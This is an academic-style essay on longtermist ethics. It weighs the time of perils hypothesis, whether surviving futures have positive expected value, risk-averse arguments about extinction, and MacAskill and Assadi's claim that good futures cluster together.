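People who think existential risk is high rarely expect it to stay high forever. According to the time of perils hypothesis, which Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan, risk is high now because we have acquired dangerous technologies, but will fall to a low level if we survive the next few centuries. If so, surviving this century helps us reach a much longer and safer future.

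For example, suppose that the risk is 20% in this century and the next, and 0.1% in each century after that. The safe period is worth 999v if we reach it. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth adds two percentage points to our chance of surviving it, and we then have an 80% chance of surviving the second perilous century. The gain is 0.02 × 0.8 × 999v, or about 16v, plus a little for the perilous centuries themselves. (The text of *High risk, low reward* puts it at 160 centuries, but the paper's formula and table give 16.)

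The table shows how much the same reduction is worth under other assumptions, with risk during the perilous period always at 20% per century.

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 perilous centuries | 5 perilous centuries | 10 perilous centuries | 50 perilous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

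The stakes are astronomical only if the perilous period is short *and* the later risk is tiny. Thorstad compares facing a 20% chance of death on each day of this weekend with facing the same chance every day this year. If the danger lasts only the weekend, it makes sense to do a great deal to stay alive. If it lasts all year, you will almost certainly die whatever you do today, so it makes sense to try to enjoy the time you have.

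A short perilous period also changes how the value of risk reduction depends on the level of risk. If the period lasts N centuries and the risk in each is r, the main part of the gain is proportional to r(1 − r)^(N−1), which is greatest when r = 1/N. With two perilous centuries, cutting the risk by a tenth is worth more as the risk rises, up to 50%. With ten, its value starts to fall once the risk passes 10%. So high estimates of present risk can support the case for survival, as people usually assume, but only if the danger will soon be over.

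The risk to humanity's survival might fall if humanity became wiser. Sagan thought that our power had outrun our wisdom, and Ord hopes that humanity will mature by acquiring virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad finds this lacking in detail. Unity, for instance, would make governments care about everyone's survival rather than only their own citizens'. But a country with 5% of the world's people has 5% of the world's reason to act, so unification would multiply its reason by at most twenty. He also doubts that voters would accept institutions much more patient than the voters themselves.

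Thorstad considers Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic argument among the best. As societies get richer, they gain less from consuming more and have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their resources on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, risk rises at first and later falls towards zero. Thorstad replies that consumption drives risk in the model, whereas people who think risk is high mostly blame technology. Safety research can also create new dangers, because anyone who can deflect asteroids away from the Earth can also deflect them towards it. And the model assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, though each country would prefer to leave the expense to others.

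The third reason is space settlement. Parfit (2017), in the last volume of *On What Matters*, suggested that if we survive the next few centuries, our descendants or successors could end the risks to humanity's survival by spreading through the galaxy. Settling other planets would protect us well against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risk over the next century at only one in ten thousand. An engineered pathogen or a hostile AI system could probably reach Mars. Distances of many light years might give people time to prepare, but Thorstad expects spreading that far to take many millennia. The last column of the table shows the stakes if the danger lasts 5,000 years.

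These doubts make the hypothesis uncertain, but the assumption of constant high risk also has problems. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 3,000 centuries, and at a constant risk of 20% per century, its chance of lasting that long would have been practically zero. Anyone who thinks the risk is now 20% must therefore think it has risen sharply, in which case it can presumably fall too. It may still seem too convenient that we live at the decisive time. William MacAskill has argued that our era is very unlikely to be especially influential, though Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, finds his definition of influence ambiguous and criticises both of his arguments.

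The hypothesis may not have to be probable. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell replies to Thorstad that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high. Suppose we give 1% credence to the view that a perilous period will last two centuries and that the risk will then be one in ten million per century. If that view were true, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth 160,000v, so the 1% credence alone adds 1,600v to its expected value. In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, on his blog *Reflective Altruism*, Thorstad calls this kind of argument the "nontrivial probability gambit". He thinks that such strong claims need extensive argument before we give them even a modest probability.

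Yetter-Chappell is right about the arithmetic, and a credence far below 1% would be hard to defend. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to put either a very high or a very low probability on humans surviving for a billion years. But expected value has to include every scenario, so a 1% chance of a long, safe and terrible future would count as well as a 1% chance of a long, safe and good one, and the total depends on the balance between them.

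Thorstad sets aside a further argument, that AI could end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that can manage every risk. This is a large gap, since many people who think existential risk is high expect much of it to come from AI. The argument also makes it harder to treat survival and the impartial good as one aim. An entity powerful enough to keep extinction risk near zero for millions of years could probably determine much else about those years, so the impartial good would depend heavily on who or what was in control, as well as on whether anyone survived.

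## Is a future in which we survive better than none?

An action that only prevents extinction promotes the impartial good if the futures it makes possible are good on average. Suppose the future is worth V on average if humanity or its descendants survive, and 0 if they die out, assuming no other civilisation would take their place. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point, with no other effects, is then worth 0.01V. If V is negative, the two aims conflict, and the more such an action raises the chance of survival, the more it reduces the impartial good.

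V can be negative even if most futures are good or harmless. Suppose that 50% of the futures in which we survive are worth +1, 49% are worth 0, and 1% are worth −X. Then

V = 0.5 × 1 + 0.49 × 0 − 0.01 × X = 0.5 − 0.01X

which is positive if X is below 50 and negative if X is above 50. So you can think a good future is fifty times as likely as a terrible one and still expect survival to make things worse, provided the terrible future is more than fifty times as bad as the good one is good. That may sound extreme, but it would be easy to satisfy if there were an upper limit to how good a future can be and no limit to how bad.

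Convergence weakens well before V reaches zero. Suppose the chance of survival is 90% and X is 40, so V is 0.1. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth 0.001. Reducing the share of surviving futures that are terrible from 1% to 0.9%, so that the other 0.1% have zero value instead, is worth 0.9 × 0.001 × 40 = 0.036, or 36 times as much. If X were 1, the same changes would be worth 0.0049 and 0.0009, and survival would be the better priority if both were equally hard to achieve. Near-perfect convergence therefore requires V to be well above zero.

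### Extrapolating from the present

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that V is positive on most views that judge actions by their outcomes. For much of the argument they assume something like the total view, and they focus on futures in which civilisation spreads through space, because those would contain nearly all beings. They include any such civilisation that began with humans, even one run by AI systems that humans no longer control.

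Brauner and Grosse-Holz start by imagining today's world copied onto many planets. Most people say they are fairly happy, and they conclude that human welfare is probably positive, though they admit that people can think their lives worth living even when their suffering outweighs their happiness. Including animals makes total welfare much less certain. Farmed land animals outnumber humans by three or four to one, and most live on factory farms, in conditions that probably make their lives worse than not existing. Wild vertebrates outnumber us by about ten thousand to one, and insects and spiders by at least a hundred million to one. Most small wild animals die painfully soon after birth.

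The sign of the total depends on how much each animal counts. Brauner and Grosse-Holz modelled this future and found that V was positive when they weighted each being by its number of neurons, but negative when they used the square root of that number. If one animal has a million times as many neurons as another, its welfare counts a million times as much under the first weighting but only a thousand times as much under the second. They add that changing other assumptions could also flip the sign, so the exercise mainly shows how little we can learn by extrapolation.

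The record of moral progress is also hard to extrapolate. Anthis (2022), in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, grants that violence, disease and poverty have declined, but points out that most of this progress has benefited a narrow range of beings. Factory farming spread during the same period. Brauner and Grosse-Holz hope that cheap substitutes for meat and wider moral concern will end it, and they may be right, but ending it wouldn't show that people had stopped exploiting minds that can't object.

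Digital minds could pose the same problem on a larger scale. If computers can support conscious experience, future societies might create vast numbers of conscious programs for work, scientific experiments or entertainment. Anthis worries that many of these minds will be small and strange, with no political power and nothing to offer in a bargain. Their owners would control them from the start. We also don't know whether such minds would be happy by default, since every mind we have studied is a product of evolution.

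### What will future agents want?

Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore turn to a more general argument, in which they compare what the agents who control the future will want with what we would want after careful reflection. These agents might want the same things as us, things we care nothing about, or exactly what we think is worst. The last possibility seems very unlikely, because there are countless things to want and few of them are the precise opposite of our own aims. Even an AI system that wanted only to make paperclips would not particularly dislike happy people.

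If this is right, agents who share our values would devote many resources to making lives go well, while hardly anyone would devote resources to making lives go badly. Bad futures would mostly contain things of little value either way, such as paperclips. The value of a typical disappointing future would then be much closer to zero than that of a typical success, and V would be positive even if successes were not especially common. In the numerical example, this is a reason to expect X to be small, or terrible futures to be rarer than 1%.

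The main weakness is that people can cause enormous suffering without wanting it. Factory farms exist because people wanted cheap meat, not because anyone wanted pigs to suffer. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that side effects like this could be devastating in the future, but they think a little concern could prevent most of the harm, because the makers of a digital mind could probably avoid most of its suffering without losing much productivity. That is plausible if the people who care are also the people who decide. But world meat consumption per person has been rising for more than fifty years, even though most people already express concern for farmed animals.

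Threats are another exception. Someone who wants your resources might threaten to create and torture many simulated people unless you hand the resources over. They don't need to enjoy cruelty; they choose torture because you would hate it. The great variety of possible aims therefore gives no protection here. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect such threats to use few resources, since uncooperative behaviour leaves everyone worse off, and Anthis notes that a threat that works needn't be carried out. But even a small share of a very large civilisation's resources could produce a great deal of suffering.

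Anthis also lists several asymmetries that could change the sign of V:

- Bad things may be simpler than good ones. A good life may need many things to go right, while one thing going wrong can ruin it. If so, suffering may be cheaper to produce and more common.
- The worst suffering may be more intense than the greatest happiness. Asked how many days of intense pleasure would make up for a day of intense pain, people tend to find the pain larger.
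- Suffering may matter more than an equal amount of happiness, if we can make sense of "equal" here.
- Creating a miserable person may be bad even if creating a happy person isn't good, or is only slightly good.

The second asymmetry might disappear in designed minds. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give an evolutionary explanation, which they credit to Carl Shulman. A single injury can end an animal's chances of reproducing, but no single meal can improve them nearly as much, so evolution made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. Engineers would not have to copy this imbalance. But redesigning minds would not affect the last two asymmetries, which are about what matters rather than how minds work.

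Anthis scored the arguments on both sides and combined his own scores and other people's in several ways. The total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40% and weakly positive 30%, and almost never highly positive. These scores are judgement calls, and he tells readers to take such estimates with "golf balls of salt". He accepts the total view and gives equal weight to a unit of good and a unit of bad, so his pessimism doesn't come from an unusual view of population ethics.

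### When preventing suffering comes first

A downside-focused view gives preventing severe suffering, or other bads, much more weight than creating goods. Suppose the terrible future contains as much suffering as the good future contains happiness, but suffering counts w times as much. Then X equals w, and V is negative once w exceeds 50. Such a view also lowers the value of the good futures. Suppose one person in a hundred suffers as intensely as the other ninety-nine are happy. Most people would call that future a success, but it scores 99 − w for every hundred people, so it is worse than nothing once w exceeds 99.

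On some views, a future in which we survive would not be better than none, even without suffering on that scale. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, describes an antinatalist position on which it would be wrong to choose survival even if all the additional people were happy and made nobody else's life worse. Roberts derives this verdict about choices from the value of outcomes by assuming that the two are closely connected, which many people would deny.

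Advocates of downside-focused views disagree about extinction. Lukas Gloor, one of several whom Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote, thinks that on such views, trying to prevent extinction is unpromising and may sometimes be harmful. He makes an exception for AI alignment, the work of giving AI systems the aims their designers intend. A hostile AI system might spread through space after killing everyone, so human extinction wouldn't remove the risk of suffering there. Gloor thinks that preventing other disasters could make the future more stable and civilised, but he tentatively doubts that this makes up for the larger stakes, and says new insights could change his mind.

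David Pearce, another philosopher they quote, thinks the answer is far from obvious even for a negative utilitarian, someone who wants only to minimise suffering. Only humans and their descendants could end the suffering of wild animals, and they might one day find suffering elsewhere that they could relieve. If so, extinction would prevent them from relieving that suffering, as well as preventing a possible disaster.

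Brauner and Grosse-Holz tried to estimate the size of this effect, using numbers they call wild guesses. They give a 20% chance that the universe already contains many beings or things we would care about on reflection. They suppose that future agents would then spend a quarter of their altruistic resources on relieving existing harms. They also assume that agents will spend forty times as much on altruistic aims as on malicious ones. Of the resources spent on either, about 5% would then relieve suffering (0.2 × 0.25 × 0.975) and 2.5% would create it, so survival would reduce suffering overall.

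But the estimate counts only suffering that agents create on purpose. It leaves out suffering they cause by accident or through indifference, which Brauner and Grosse-Holz elsewhere treat as one of the main dangers. If this suffering equalled what agents would create on purpose with another 2.5% of the resources, the benefit would disappear. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also call their figure for relief an upper bound, because there may not be enough existing suffering to absorb the effort. The possibility of rescue is a good reason for pessimists to be less confident, but these numbers can't show that survival is good by pessimists' standards.

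### Can we leave the decision to our descendants?

If we can't tell whether the future will be good, perhaps we should leave the decision to people who can. Our descendants will probably know more than we do about ethics, consciousness and the universe. If they find that spreading through space would do more harm than good, they can decide against it, whereas extinction is irreversible. The value of keeping this choice open is called option value.

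The argument looks very strong in the 50/49/1 example. If our descendants prevented every terrible future, X would no longer matter and V would be at least 0.5. Even someone who thought X was a million would then want humanity to survive.

The people in charge of a terrible future are the least likely to stop it. Those who would choose not to settle space for moral reasons would probably have settled it fairly humanely. Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose we are unsure whether, after reflection, we would hold a downside-focused view or a balanced view that also values creating good things. We are also unsure whether the future will belong to indifferent agents or to good agents who hold whatever view we would hold after reflection. The table gives the value of settling space in each of the four cases, all equally likely.

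| View we would hold after reflection | Indifferent agents in control | Good agents in control |
|---|---|---|
| Downside-focused | −100 | −10 (or 0 if they decide not to settle) |
| Balanced | −5 | 100 |

Without the option to stay at home, the average is −3.75. With it, the good agents replace −10 with 0, and the average rises to −1.25. If everyone used the option whenever settling space would be bad, the average would be 25. So the option adds 2.5 out of a possible 28.75, or less than a tenth, because nobody uses it in the case that is worth −100.

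Even good agents would find the option hard to use. They would have to recognise that settlement was bad, resist strong economic incentives, and prevent every group that disagreed from leaving. A civilisation only slightly wiser than ours might manage none of this. In another of Brauner and Grosse-Holz's models, with a 90% interval of −0.9 to 0.9 for the value of the future, the option was worth only 0.07.

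Option value is larger if our doubts are mostly about ethics and we trust the people who will be in charge. If we mostly doubt that those people will care, there's little point in deferring to them. So option value gives us a reason to prevent not only extinction but also outcomes such as a lasting dictatorship, since a dictator could take away everyone else's power to use the option.

### Does caution favour extinction?

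So far we have compared futures by expected value, which weights a small chance of disaster strictly by its probability. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, asks what happens if we are more cautious. He imagines a birdwatcher, Sheila, who can go to a reserve where she will certainly see 49 new species, or one where she has a 50% chance of seeing 100 and a 50% chance of seeing none. Each species gives her the same pleasure. The second reserve has the higher expected value, but it seems reasonable for her to choose the first.

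Pettigrew uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak that allows this. Suppose an option has three possible outcomes, worth u₁, u₂ and u₃ from worst to best, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. Its risk-weighted value is

u₁ + R(p₂ + p₃) × (u₂ − u₁) + R(p₃) × (u₃ − u₂)

You start with the worst outcome and add each possible improvement, weighted by a function R of the chance of doing at least that well. If R(p) = p, this is ordinary expected value. If R(p) = p^1.5, a 50% chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 0.35, so Sheila would choose 36 species for certain over the gamble. Pettigrew considers this a moderate degree of risk aversion.

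He then applies the theory to four possible futures. The unit is one year of human life at an extraordinary level of happiness, and the long futures contain ten billion people for a billion years.

| Future | Value | Probability if we do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
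| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

One hypothetical charity reduces the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and another peacefully increases it by the same amount. The probabilities of the other outcomes rise or fall in proportion. In expectation, the first charity adds about a billion very happy years of life and the second removes as many, because the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one.

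With R(p) = p^1.5, the ranking reverses. The weight on the long happy future falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 3 in 100 million, while the weight on the miserable future rises from 10 in 100 million to 15 in 100 million. Preventing extinction makes both futures slightly more likely, which adds about three times as much weight to the miserable one. The charity that hastens extinction ranks first, doing nothing second, and preventing extinction last. On these figures, the reversal happens once the exponent passes about 1.4.

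Pettigrew finds that the result holds whatever the initial chance of extinction, and that counting future AI minds as well as humans strengthens the case for hastening extinction. The result depends more on what we value. If great art and science made the long happy future much more than 2.5 times as good, without making the miserable one any worse, preventing extinction could be the better choice at an exponent of 1.5, but at 1.6 even a factor of 8 would not be enough.

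Pettigrew also argues that people who don't mind risk should be cautious when they choose for others. He thinks a lead climber roped to several companions should turn back if some of them wouldn't want to risk a bad fall, even if most would go on. Many future people will presumably be risk-averse too.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that the climber should turn back because her companions haven't consented to a serious risk of harm, which doesn't require giving cautious people's attitudes extra weight. They add that our choices affect which people will exist, and so which attitudes there will be to respect. They describe someone who can have a child in her turbulent twenties or a different child in her stable thirties. The first child would face a gamble in life and grow up cautious, while the second would have a safe life and grow up to love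 risk. Each child's attitude to risk favours having had the other, so if she must respect her child's attitude, she chooses wrongly whatever she does. Mogensen, in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, also objects to the claim that respect for future people's attitudes requires caution on their behalf.

These replies don't help someone who is herself risk-averse, but she still has better options than hastening extinction. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that if we can reduce the chance of a long miserable future, it's always better to shift that probability to a happy or mediocre future than to extinction, however cautious we are. Pettigrew's own calculations give this some support. When he lets both charities also improve the futures in which we survive, their ranking becomes much more sensitive to the degree of risk aversion, and the charity that prevents extinction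 can rank higher.

Pettigrew says he doesn't know what to conclude from his result, and he hopes readers will neither redirect their donations nor reject the framework he started from. Many people will take the result to show that something is wrong with adding up happiness and suffering across billions of years, or with judging actions only by their outcomes. Others will say that we should be neutral about risk when choosing on behalf of everyone. All of these responses have drawbacks, which is why the argument is a puzzle and not just a mistake. The result is awkward for convergence because the two calculations use the same futures and probabilities and differ only in how they treat risk.

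### Why do so few pessimists want extinction?

Declining to fund the prevention of extinction is very different from trying to cause it. Brian Tomasik, a writer who prioritizes reducing suffering, has said that he doesn't support efforts to reduce existential risks other than those from AI. He recommends that negative utilitarians work on projects that more clearly reduce suffering. A commenter on *Arguments for Why Preventing Human Extinction is Wrong*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that most people in that community with suffering-focused views don't endorse causing extinction. That is one person's impression, but it fits what the writers quoted here say about themselves.

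One reason is moral uncertainty. Whether V is positive or negative depends on how to weigh happiness against suffering, which beings are conscious, and what people will do in circumstances nobody has seen. We should expect to be wrong about some of these questions, and extinction would leave no chance to correct our mistakes.

Nearly everyone wants humanity to continue, so a pessimist who worked against that would also turn potential allies against her and lead them to obstruct her other projects. If she instead works to protect animals or prevent cruelty towards digital minds, optimists can help, because they want those things too. Both sides can then get much of what they care about most.

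Killing people is also wrong on most moral views, whatever the expected value of the future. A constraint against seriously harming people without their consent rules out causing extinction by any method that could plausibly work. You can accept this constraint and still think that an empty universe would be better than the one we should expect. An antinatalist who commented on the post takes roughly this position, and denies that anyone is obliged to end humanity. He adds that animals suffer an immense amount, and asks who would deal with that if we didn't.

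Even someone who rejected all such constraints would have practical reasons not to try to cause human extinction. Les Knight, who founded the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, accepts that it would need everyone to comply. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that any realistic attempt would therefore be violent and could make a long, miserable future more likely. A failed attempt might leave survivors with worse institutions and more reason to fear each other.

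So pessimists have good reason to work on improving the futures in which humanity survives, and they can often do this alongside people who want humanity to survive. Both groups could support a treaty that prevents a major war. They would disagree about a stocked underground shelter, which raises the chance that some people survive but does little to improve how their descendants will live.

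## Are surviving futures either excellent or worthless?

Even if surviving futures are good on average, some may be much better than others. Someone pursuing the impartial good could then help by making survival more likely or by making the surviving futures better. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, William MacAskill and Guive Assadi separate these two effects. They compare each action x with a baseline b, in which we waste whatever time or money we control. The action's effect on expected value is

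ΔEV_x = (P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b)

P_x is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe if we take the action, and K_x is the expected value of the future if we take it and avoid one. P_b and K_b are the same quantities for the baseline, and a future with a catastrophe is assigned a value of zero. The first term is the action's existential impact and the second is its trajectory impact.

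In the world government case, P_b is 0.99 and P_x is 1. If K_b is 1, then K_x is 0.95. The existential impact is 0.01 × 1 = +0.01, the trajectory impact is 1 × (−0.05) = −0.05, and the total is −0.04. So the government does five times as much harm through the quality of the future as it does good through survival. (We could also split the total by using K_x in the first term and P_b in the second, which gives +0.0095 and −0.0495. The choice matters more for actions that change both quantities a lot.)

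The two aims would rarely conflict like this if trajectory impact were always tiny. The main reason to think it is tiny is a claim MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy, which holds that nearly all the probability lies in two clusters of futures, one worth close to nothing and the other worth close to some very high value, and that no action can move us outside them. K_x would then be almost the same for every action, and we could influence only P_x.

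The high cluster also has to be narrow compared with our influence over which cluster we end up in. Suppose it runs from 98 to 100. A project with a 0.1% chance of preventing a catastrophe is worth about 0.1, while one with a 0.1% chance of moving us from the bottom of the cluster to the top is worth only 0.002. But a project certain to move us from bottom to top would be worth 2, twenty times as much as the first. MacAskill and Assadi assume for the sake of argument that differences within a cluster don't matter much.

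If surviving futures were all either excellent or worthless, avoiding existential catastrophe would be a good guide to the impartial good, but survival might still be a poor one. Suppose there's a 10% chance of extinction, a 30% chance of surviving in a worthless state and a 60% chance of an excellent future. Shifting one percentage point from worthless survival to excellence wouldn't change the chance of survival, but it would be worth more than reducing the chance of extinction by one point, because a third of the futures gained that way would be worthless. For survival to be a near-perfect guide, almost all surviving futures have to be excellent.

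Bostrom treated Dichotomy as a matter of degree. In a 2013 reply to Beckstead, he wrote that thinking in terms of existential risk is most helpful when the likely futures divide fairly cleanly into very good and very bad, and less helpful when they are spread out in between. He accepted that in some scenarios global values and coordination might vary more or less continuously, and that how well things turn out would vary with them.

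### Would good civilisations end up alike?

In the same reply, Bostrom mentioned the idea that "many sufficiently good future civilizations would over time asymptote to the optimal track". MacAskill and Assadi take this to mean that a civilisation good enough to achieve, say, 1% of the possible value will go on to achieve 90%. Similarly, an object passing a planet either escapes its gravity or gets pulled in.

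This argument would work even if civilisations didn't end up at the best state. If every surviving civilisation ended up equally mediocre, we still couldn't do much about K_x, and survival would be what mattered as long as mediocrity was better than nothing.

Competition might have this effect. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over it. In the future, digital minds might compete for work so fiercely that they lose every trait that doesn't help them compete, which could include consciousness. That would be a moral disaster in which the survivors become alike and end up in the low cluster.

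Assadi thinks that a world government, strong coordination between major powers, or technology that strongly favours defence could each prevent an evolutionary future. If we think an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these, its probability is at least the probability that all three fail to appear. For example, if each has a 50% chance of failing to appear given that the earlier ones also failed to appear, the probability is at least 12.5%. The world government case is harder to judge than this calculation implies, because such a government might eliminate some diversity but also stop competition from destroying much more.

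MacAskill and Assadi doubt that all surviving civilisations would end up alike. They ask us to imagine an immortal dictator who controls the whole world. Competition doesn't constrain him, so the future depends on what he wants. He might learn what is good and not care. Or, if believing that something is good would automatically motivate him to pursue it, he might avoid learning what is good to keep his present aims. So we can't rely on power and time to make people good, though a defender of Dichotomy could reply that such dictators are unlikely.

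Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers the broader question of whether most people with power would come to hold the correct moral view and act on it. People already agree widely that health, wealth and freedom are good. But these things are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may not last once everyone has plenty. Someone who thinks only pleasant experience matters and someone who thinks getting what you want matters would both cure a child's malaria today. If they could redesign minds, the first might create beings in uniform bliss with hardly any desires, which the second would consider a terrible waste.

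The outlook is uncertain with or without objective moral facts. If there are such facts, the correct moral view may seem alien to most people. They might refuse to learn it, or believe it but not act on it, as many of us do with arguments for giving more to charity. If there aren't, it's hard to see why people who start with different intuitions and reflect in different ways would reach the same moral views. Even two people who become classical utilitarians could disagree about which of a vast number of possible experiences is best, and so about what to fill the universe with.

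Much better advice might help. Forethought expects superintelligent AI advisers to clear up many factual disputes and mistakes in reasoning, but people may choose advisers who share their outlook, as politicians do. One reader of MacAskill and Assadi's essay argued, more hopefully, that people who want to do whatever is best should come to agree as they share what they know. That may be true of people with this open-ended aim, but sharing information needn't lead to agreement between someone who simply wants to help chickens and someone who simply wants to help cows.

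Another argument for moral convergence requires only a weak desire to do good. Suppose a person's preferences have the form U = f(x) + g(y), where x is what she spends on herself and y is what she spends on doing good. Each extra dollar she spends on herself matters less to her than the last, but every dollar she spends on doing good matters equally. Economists call such preferences quasilinear. If U = ln(x) + y/10,000,000, for example, she spends her first $10 million on herself and the rest on doing good, so with $10 billion she gives away 99.9%. If future people are extremely rich, even slightly altruistic people might therefore devote nearly everything to doing good.

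The weak point is that other desires can also be insatiable. Someone might want to keep doubling their lifespan, or to collect as many galaxies as possible. If many people each want to be the richest person alive, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. People with insatiable moral desires might also have the wrong ones, and use their galaxies to build temples to their god.

Forethought finds little sign of the effect among the very rich today. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield around $800 billion a year at a 5% real return, but they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. This is weak evidence, since some of them may give later and their wealth is tiny compared with the resources of a galaxy. But the argument mainly supports the claim that most resources will go toward satisfying insatiable desires, and we'd need a further reason to think that those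 desires will be for what is actually good.

### Is there a ceiling on value?

The second defence of Dichotomy is that a near-best future may be easy to reach because value has an upper limit. Suppose the value of an outcome is f(W), where W is total wellbeing and f always rises with W but never passes a certain level. If f is tanh, which never reaches 1, a future with three units of wellbeing has a value of 0.995, and making that future a million times bigger would add less than 0.005. If nearly all surviving futures contain at least three units, nearly all are close to the maximum.

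This fits some common intuitions. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live wonderfully happy lives, free to do almost anything that doesn't hurt others, with little suffering among animals or digital minds. Hardly anyone would give this up for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of extinction. But refusing that gamble only means we think the utopia is worth more than a thousandth of the best future. To think it worth at least 90% of the best, we'd have to refuse even an almost 90% chance of the best future with a slightly more than 10% chance of extinction, and fewer people would be sure about refusing that.

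The limit also has to be at the right level. If it's too high, many futures will fall well short of it, and if it's too low, the world may already be close to it, so there would be little to gain by surviving. Limits of this kind also make the value of what we do today depend on how much wellbeing exists elsewhere, including in ancient societies, and that wellbeing seems irrelevant.

Terrible futures pose the hardest problem. Imagine that all the resources of the solar system go to keeping vast numbers of beings in excruciating pain for very long lives. We could leave things as they are, or use a technology that will either end everything painlessly or produce ten times as many sufferers. If ten times as many is ten times as bad, we should use the technology only if the chance of a painless end is above 90%. (The essay gives the threshold as "less than 0.1", which is correct for the chance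 of the larger hell.) Many people will find that plausible, and however bad a hell is, it seems that making it big enough would make it twice as bad. So there may be no lower limit on value to match the upper one.

If so, limited value is a reason to fear survival. Suppose that the common-sense utopia is near the upper limit, and that one star system filled with misery is about as bad as the utopia is good. There are roughly 10²² star systems within reach, so filling them all with misery would be about 10²² times as bad as the utopia is good. If the chance of that is greater than 1 in 10²², our survival is bad in expectation, even if every other outcome is utopia. This is an extreme version of the earlier example in which X, the badness of a terrible future, could be as large as we liked.

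A defender of Dichotomy might respond by limiting badness too. An upper limit on value was attractive partly because it stops tiny chances of enormous value from dominating every decision, and it would be odd to let tiny chances of enormous suffering dominate instead. But limiting badness means giving up the intuition about the larger hell, and it doesn't always rescue Dichotomy. Forethought points out that if goods and bads have separate limits, a very large civilisation might reach both. It could then have a billion happy people for each miserable one and still be worth nothing overall. The defence works best if we subtract all the suffering from all the happiness before applying a limit.

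Reaching the limit may also be hard. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) call a future "mostly great" if it achieves at least half the value of the best feasible one, defined as how the future would go if it went better than in 99.99% of cases. They argue that even a rich and free society could fall far short of this without noticing. People might own digital minds that deserve rights, or give votes to so many digital minds that distinctively human values are lost. They might fill the universe with bliss when what matters is friendship and understanding, or the reverse.

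Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest treating the value of the future as a product of many factors, to show how easily small flaws compound. If seven factors matter and a society scores 90% on each, it achieves only 0.9⁷, or about 48%, of the possible value. A score near zero on any one factor brings the total close to zero. This is a reason to doubt that good futures are easy to reach. It is also a reason to doubt Dichotomy, because societies that score 70%, 80% and 90% on each factor would be spread out between worthless and excellent.

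### Are the best uses of resources in a class of their own?

The third defence is almost the opposite of the second. It holds that all other futures are close to worthless compared with near-best ones. MacAskill and Assadi use "valorium" to mean whatever produces the most value from a given amount of resources. If pleasure is all that matters, for example, valorium might be the kind of computer that generates the most pleasure per joule.

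They make the claim precise by considering all the ways future civilisations might use resources, weighted by likelihood. They set aside harmful uses and any that are at least 90% as efficient as the use at the 99.9th percentile. The claim is that the remaining uses are on average less than a thousandth as efficient as those within 10% of the very best.

It's tempting to defend this by noting that almost all possible arrangements of matter are worthless. But almost all arrangements of matter also fail to be cars, and General Motors still makes cars. We need to know about the uses that people are likely to choose, and there the evidence is thin and points both ways:

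- In one survey, more than half of the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Dostoevsky wrote that a few seconds of the bliss he felt before epileptic seizures might be worth ten years of life.
- Our sense of brightness, loudness and weight rises roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and there is some evidence that pleasant feelings behave similarly. That would make enormous peaks less likely, although a newborn child could still bring far more joy than any amount of ice cream.
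- Most people would probably prefer ten years as good as the best moments of their lives to three days of the best possible experience followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years. Three days is a little under a thousandth of ten years, so this preference suggests that the best possible experience isn't a thousand times better than our own best.

We can infer little from any of this about minds designed to be happy, and we may be unable to imagine their best experiences. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about the claim, and it's hard to see how anyone could be confident either way.

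This defence, though, weakens the case for the survival aim more than it supports it. If only valorium matters, most surviving futures may be in the low cluster. Suppose the chance of survival is 90%, and 5% of surviving futures are full of valorium while the rest are worth nothing. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.05 percentage points to the chance of a valuable future. Raising the share of surviving futures with valorium from 5% to 6% adds 0.9 percentage points, or 18 times as much. Maxipok would still be right in this case, but only because it counts 95% of surviving futures as existential catastrophes.

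### What if different groups share the universe?

All three defences are weaker if no single group controls the future. Some groups might use their resources in the best possible way while others use theirs badly, and one person might spend part of her wealth on good causes and part on a moon of her own. MacAskill and Assadi argue that the total value of the future could then fall anywhere between the two clusters, even if valorium is vastly better than everything else.

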